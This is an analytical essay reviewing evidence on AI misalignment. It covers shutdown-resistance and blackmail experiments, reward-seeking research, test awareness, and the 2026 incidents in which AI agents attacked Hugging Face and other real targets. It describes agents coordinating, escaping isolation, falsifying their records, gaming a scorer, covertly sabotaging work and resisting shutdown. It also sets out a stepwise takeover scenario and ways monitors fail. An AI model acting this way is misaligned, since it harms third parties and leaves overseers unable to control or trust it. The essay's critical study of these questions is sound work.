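| No advance warning, but shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

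Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Palisade had tried its own clarifications, but some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda put Palisade's wording into their version of the test, it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that behaviour so sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They see the test as a warning about accidents, in which unclear instructions cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

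This reply refutes the idea that the models valued their own survival. Palisade's researchers agree, and attribute most of the resistance to something like a drive to finish the task. But the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one critic objects that an agent that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its work is doing what the theory predicts. Nanda answers that if a plain instruction can override this reasoning, developers can set limits on agents in ordinary language. The critic doubts that anyone could write an instruction for every harmful shortcut in advance. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because they tested only one shortcut, which everyone already knew about.

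Thorstad adds that nobody stood to be hurt in the maths test, whereas a catastrophe would ruin many of the things an agent might care about, which would give it a reason to accept shutdown. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but thinks much more evidence is needed to show that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

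### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, has repeated several mistakes from earlier research on ape language. In the 1970s several teams believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and people took this for a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want better experiments because the risk may be serious.

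Critics object first to the use of anecdotes as evidence. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. This criticism applies more to the blackmail study's public reputation than to the study itself. The study reports counts for every model, but it became famous for one threatening email.

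Missing controls are a bigger problem for the shutdown tests. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, a model that receives two conflicting instructions will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. Nobody would see this as an existential risk if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. The version in which shutdown comes after the maths is close to the comparison they ask for, and the resistance disappeared in that version. The blackmail study had a control, but it only shows what triggered the blackmail, not whether a less contrived threat would also trigger it.

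The critics also find the theory weak, because few papers specify what would distinguish scheming from following instructions or playing a role. Anthropic's results partly address this objection. Simple obedience doesn't explain well why Claude Opus 4 usually chose blackmail even when nobody had given it a goal, or why it still did so in more than a third of runs where it was told not to.

Role-play explains the behaviour better, so the complaint about mentalistic language matters here. Anthropic described models as willing to "intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals", whereas Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Anthropic's own later work gives the actor comparison surprisingly strong support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's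 safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not fully cover situations where the model acted as an agent. In the situations it missed, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

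This changes the likely cause of the behavior and how to fix it, but it is only mildly reassuring, because an agent playing a blackmailer still sends the email if it has a working account.

It is still unclear how much these results depend on prompts that urge the model to pursue a goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming once it removed such language, which businesses rarely use in their prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language, and some of their models still interfered with the shutdown of other models.

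### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

A year after the ape paper, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment that meets most of that paper's criteria. It concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses an automated grader to score a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both aims produce the same behaviour, so observers can't tell from the behaviour which one the model has learned.

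*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whose wishes a model follows by changing what it believed. The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

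They applied this to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All four came from one training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents of any kind.

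Another part of the study tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents said the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Each figure is based on about 300 runs. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

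The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. Documents describing the grader as valuing task completion therefore changed its behavior little, while those describing the grader as valuing honesty made it keep its promise. One interpretation is that the model already assumed the grader valued task completion.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified the right aim. It worked less well on the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then applied the method to two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding preference, the average shift in the grader's favour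 rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

This design meets the objections of Summerfield and colleagues better than the earlier two. It tests a theory's prediction of a rise that might not have appeared, and it defines reward-seeking by changes in behaviour rather than by the model's supposed motives. It still uses the word "belief", but for something the researchers manipulated. The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. The tasks were also short and simple, the increase was uneven across tests, and training on fake documents might have altered the models in ways nobody checked. I would treat the result as good evidence that this kind of training can make a model side with its grader, but only moderate evidence that it usually does.

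### What newer models do

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation that produced the 2025 blackmail rates.

The training method affects whether a lower blackmail rate carries over to better behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like the blackmail test lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour on separate tests. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The researchers also trained an experimental model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This reduced misbehaviour on the blackmail test and similar ones as much as training on the test-like scenarios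 had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

Anthropic used the imitation tests only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so later models' scores of zero are more informative. But the later models' training data may have included descriptions of the blackmail scenario, and a good score on a published test is always somewhat ambiguous.

Researchers still find new failures when they test new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which agents secretly altered work they objected to, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled data, or coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, the agent worked at an AI company and disagreed with an experiment its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them.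 Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs, though many blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

These numbers can't be used to rank the models. With 20 runs, 11 covert cases are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. The researchers also developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would produce the behaviour in that model. The results do show that some related behaviour remained after the blackmail behaviour was fixed.

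### When models recognise the test

All of these counts are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic looked at this in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. In 500 runs, the model called it an evaluation 65% of the time and real 21% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It chose blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called evaluations and 55.1% of those it called real.

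If those statements reflect what drove the behaviour, ordinary tests may underestimate the danger. But the verdicts weren't assigned at random, so some of the reasoning that led the model towards blackmail may also have led it to call the situation real. A model's stated reasoning can also differ from what produced its output, as Anthropic acknowledges. The blackmail rate across all 500 runs was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict, so one could report very different headline figures from the same experiment.

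Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In the shutdown experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the runs in which Gemini did not comply at once. In 33% of them, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% in such runs when Gemini had received an advance warning. The researchers compare this to an escape room in which a player is told that taking the key will end the game, and assumes the real challenge is to get round that rule. A model that breaks rules because it treats a task as a game might follow them in real work.

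A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being evaluated or badly because the story is obviously artificial, so recognition alone doesn't show which way the result is biased. In the sabotage scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model's. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that means very little with so few runs.

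A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the runs in which it mentions one doesn't solve the problem. Developers report on this in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's test results. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized". According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

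Summerfield and colleagues would object to some of this vocabulary. They note that a model can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations without knowing anything about its own situation, much as software can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its computer is. This is a fair criticism of the early studies of test awareness, which asked models about transcripts of other conversations. It is weaker when a model writes during a task that the task may be a test and then acts on that.

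This ambiguity matters in practice because companies rely partly on such tests when they decide whether to release a model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

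## What the incidents of 2026 show

The disclosures that made Anthropic less certain were about AI agents that attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. This happened in July 2026 at OpenAI and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Anthropic found four cases in its own records. The testers had asked all of these agents to hack something, but not the companies and people they targeted.

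### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack to decide which safeguards are needed. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program and must use a known weakness in it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards because filters that block hacking would hide what a model can do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

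Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness does not give access to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

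OpenAI meant each of the agents to work alone, but on 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where others could find it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that by 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

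Within hours, the agents had a method that produced the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, but in both accounts they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not in fact check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not improve their scores.

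On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and involved about 700 agents. The investigators looked at 533 agents that were already in contact with the others when the attack began, and over 90% joined in. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

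According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Most of the agents leading the attack stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19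 July led OpenAI to them, and the company disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July.

### The UK test and Anthropic's own cases

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

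The rate of 9 runs in 43 does not reliably indicate how often Mythos 5 would do this by itself, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The set-up also contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

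The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the run from partway through and editing the summary of events that the model relied on. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that some versions of the summary identified the target as a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When the researchers separately asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes. These results don't completely rule out confusion, because a model can treat such a notice as part of the exercise, and Mythos 5's reasoning frequently described real targets as simulated.

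Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

In the cases from Anthropic's own evaluations, the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them online. Anthropic found four incidents involving seven runs, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out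 they were real, although in most re-runs it continued. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

These incidents were milder than the Hugging Face attack. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to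 recognise a real system. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

These are the best-documented cases, but The Decoder reports that METR had already recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What happened and what did not

The table applies the four grades of support to the main claims that people have drawn from these incidents.

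| Claim | Highest grade so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outside organisations when nobody has told them to | Realised harm, on a small scale | Code and data taken from Hugging Face; a company's records deleted by Opus 4.7 |
| Agents meant to work alone organise a harmful project together | Realised harm, on a small scale | About 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack |
| An agent keeps attacking after being told that its target is a real person | Laboratory behaviour | AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 run |
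| Agents collect access and credentials because these could be useful later | Incident outside the laboratory | Agents gathering resources for the group during the OpenAI incident |
| Agents seek power for its own sake | Argument alone | None in these incidents |
| Agents escape human control permanently | Argument alone | None: people regained control each time |
| Agents cause mass harm | Argument alone | None |

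The agents' pursuit of access and credentials matters most for the theory of instrumental convergence. Hadshar found no convincing real-world case of it when reviewing the evidence, but OpenAI now reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI systems seek power as a means to other goals, so the lack of a desire for power for its own sake is less reassuring than it sounds.

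However, the power-seeking was closely tied to the test. One agent that organised much of the cheating pursued the attack in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in ExploitGym. It seems to have stopped pursuing it when other agents found no connection. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

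The agents' concern with the scorer fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader. It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do this. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents worked in teams. The same training might also explain why agents helped each other.

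The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control under the UN panel's definition, which covers temporary episodes, but not under the stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, because there was a clear path to regaining control. Even so, most of the agents leading the attack had stopped before Hugging Face or OpenAI intervened, and nobody has explained why.

### Was this more than halfway to a takeover?

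Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation in a personal essay published the same week as their report. She compared the attack with the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, over a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs, and they handed work over to successors. Relative to the earlier reward hacking, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far the behavior had progressed toward takeover, not how likely a takeover is.

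Cotra argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up what she calls a rogue deployment, a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months, which means by about the end of February 2027. Several more steps would have to follow before a takeover:

- The hidden agents bring newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems that might detect them.
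- The company delegates more of its work to AI, until the group controls how it develops future models.
- Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize power.

She takes seriously the facts that are hardest to dismiss as ordinary cheating. The agents divided up the work, made sacrifices for the group, and gained administrator access inside OpenAI. They continued for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. A future group of more capable models with the same access could do much more.

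Cotra's argument has to assume that the agents' aims would change. When the agents that Wijk and colleagues saw reasoned about falsifying records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Cotra replies that they could easily have focused on fooling human investigators instead. That may be true, but it only shows that they had the ability. A hidden group of agents would also need a goal that lasted after the test was over. When one agent handed its research to another in July, both had the same task, so the handover shows only that a project can outlast a single agent.

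She also has to assume that the group would be competent enough to stay hidden for a long time. The agents in July got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. More capable models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a rogue deployment would have to make very few to stay hidden.

Finally, the company would have to miss it. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on the old transcripts and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can therefore fail even when the model isn't trying to deceive it.

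The 50% figure adds little to this argument, because there is no agreed scale for distance to a takeover, and the second half could be far harder than the first. Cotra's warning about a rogue deployment is more useful because it extrapolates from observed behaviour, over a period short enough to check. The later steps depend on how companies and governments respond, and the July transcripts contain almost no evidence about that.

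### Was it just bad engineering?

Others blame poor engineering and security, and Tucker and colleagues' criticism of OpenAI's oversight fits this view. There is plenty of evidence for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders handling the response understood what the messages meant.

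After the incident, OpenAI's researchers built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which include safeguards, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

Poor engineering explains how the agents got out and why OpenAI took so long to notice, and it helps explain why the known cases come from tests rather than ordinary use. But it explains the whole episode only if the behaviour came from the set-up and would disappear if the set-up were better.

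The other incidents count against that assumption. AISI had given its agents internet access, so they didn't need to break out of anything, yet Mythos 5 still chose to attack outsiders. Anthropic's replays changed the model but kept the situation much the same, and the attack rate dropped from 83% to 13% or less. In OpenAI's evaluation, changing the safeguards while keeping the same model also made a large difference. The risk therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and better security only addresses the surroundings.

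OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Faulty training can be called bad engineering too, but much of the concern about misalignment is that developers can reward behaviour they don't want without noticing. They also don't know how to remove it reliably. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30% of the time.

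The OpenAI incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, though Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and the published details are embarrassing for OpenAI.

### Dangerous without being autonomous

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate about what the agents wanted is mostly a distraction. Its two writers have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe, and say they have no special expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say training rewarded the agents for cheating, and the agents then used what they had learned when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. But they argue that software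 "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", and they are more worried about governments and criminals using these abilities on purpose.

This view has the advantage of relying on what the agents were able to do, which is the least disputed finding. They found previously unknown security flaws and combined them to break into two companies' systems. This ability is dangerous whether or not an agent has goals, because it would be just as useful to a criminal. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon.

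The essay is less convincing when it treats the lack of volition as a reason to worry less about misalignment. Its own explanation, that models learn to cheat in training and then cheat in new situations, is very close to what alignment researchers fear. Carlsmith's argument requires only effective planning, not volition, and the transcripts contain many examples of such planning.

The writers also call misalignment an incoherent concept, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules of a task. That is a fair complaint about how loosely people use the word, but it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness and did something else.

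Critics' strongest objection is that people have extrapolated too far from extreme tests. They point out that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models running with reasonable safeguards. Anthropic likewise thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

However, this is reassuring only if the most capable agents always run with those safeguards, and in July they did not. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that only the company that built it could use, so restricting access to the model would not have prevented the attack. AISI concludes that harm can arise when capable agents work with privileged access inside research organisations, as well as when people misuse public models.

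## Who produces the evidence and whether it is trusted

The public knows about the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly because OpenAI let three outsiders read the transcripts. Details about frontier AI and its risks have likewise come mostly from the companies that sell it, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press). Outside testers often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

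A company can give a false impression by choosing what to test and which results to release, even if every number it publishes is accurate. Readers therefore need to know both what outsiders concluded from the evidence and on what terms they saw it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues describe the terms of their access to OpenAI in unusual detail. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety research group. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

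They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI added one of the questions and chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could say whether the removals mattered. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One noted removal concerned how the internal model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed them to publish at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred.

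METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. AI agents did much of the reading because there were around 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. One missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

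A reader can conclude quite a lot from work done on these terms about what the agents did in those few days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found through its own search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first batch. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript, a check that would make it hard for a company to hide much. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

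However, the lack of findings on the excluded subjects is not evidence either way. The report gives no reason to think that the attack was a one-off or that OpenAI's repairs will work, and the warning signs that Axios traced to late May fell outside the dates it covered. The investigators also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but any bias in the wording probably favours OpenAI.

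Other reviews have placed tighter limits on what the evaluator could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In November, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

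That is a reasonable argument, though it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong the hidden evidence is. One reason to trust that judgment is that METR doesn't simply endorse what it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

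### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger rather than hiding it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio makes a similar case in a business magazine article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic was preparing what Chan and Huamani called potentially the biggest initial public offering ever.

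The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect) that the industry has been able to set the terms of the debate because journalists assume that whoever builds a technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball thinks AI executives have promoted a myth of geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves. He doesn't claim that they are necessarily lying, so evidence of their sincerity wouldn't refute his argument.

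The newsletter Big Technology replies that these warnings hurt the companies: "If it’s a marketing attempt, it’s a massive failure." Politicians have used the warnings to call for hearings and for pauses on data centres, just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations and go public. The newsletter also criticises the doomsayers, calling their percentages guesswork.

This reply is a strong argument against the idea of a co-ordinated campaign, but a weaker one against the claim that some executives benefited from such talk for years, because a pitch can attract investors first and regulators later. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is sceptical of extinction forecasts, was about right when she said in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people the warnings might be marketing "at least in part".

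Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story doesn't fit the history well. He himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company, and Turing and Wiener worried about this decades earlier. He is right that a job at an AI company doesn't give anyone special knowledge of the odds of extinction. Another of his articles, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. If so, insiders who say that everything is under control are also less reliable.

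Companies' claims that a model is astonishingly powerful or safe enough to release need outside checking, because both help to sell it. An embarrassing admission, like OpenAI's in July, serves the company much less, so there is less reason to doubt it. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Hugging Face also published its own account of the break-in, so readers can assess the incident without trusting an executive's motives.

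### Researchers who speak out

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. In a post quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

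Press accounts disagree about who left Anthropic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* refers to "researchers" leaving, and the Irish Times describes the person behind the 10% figure as a whistleblower. Coxon resigned, but the figure came from Evan Hubinger. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, but he spoke as a current Anthropic safety researcher and said the company was "trying its best".

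Coxon's post is useful evidence of what people inside these companies believe, which outsiders can't easily see. He wrote that those building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His account counts against the theory that the fear is only for show, but it is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, and Ball is right that the claims themselves were not new.

People like Coxon have incentives both for and against speaking out. Big Technology notes that speaking out can be a good career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings. But someone who quits gives up a very well-paid job, and perhaps shares in a company about to go public. Resignations are also a poor measure of what employees think overall. Content employees have no reason to announce it, so a few dramatic departures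 would be visible whether or not most of their colleagues agreed.

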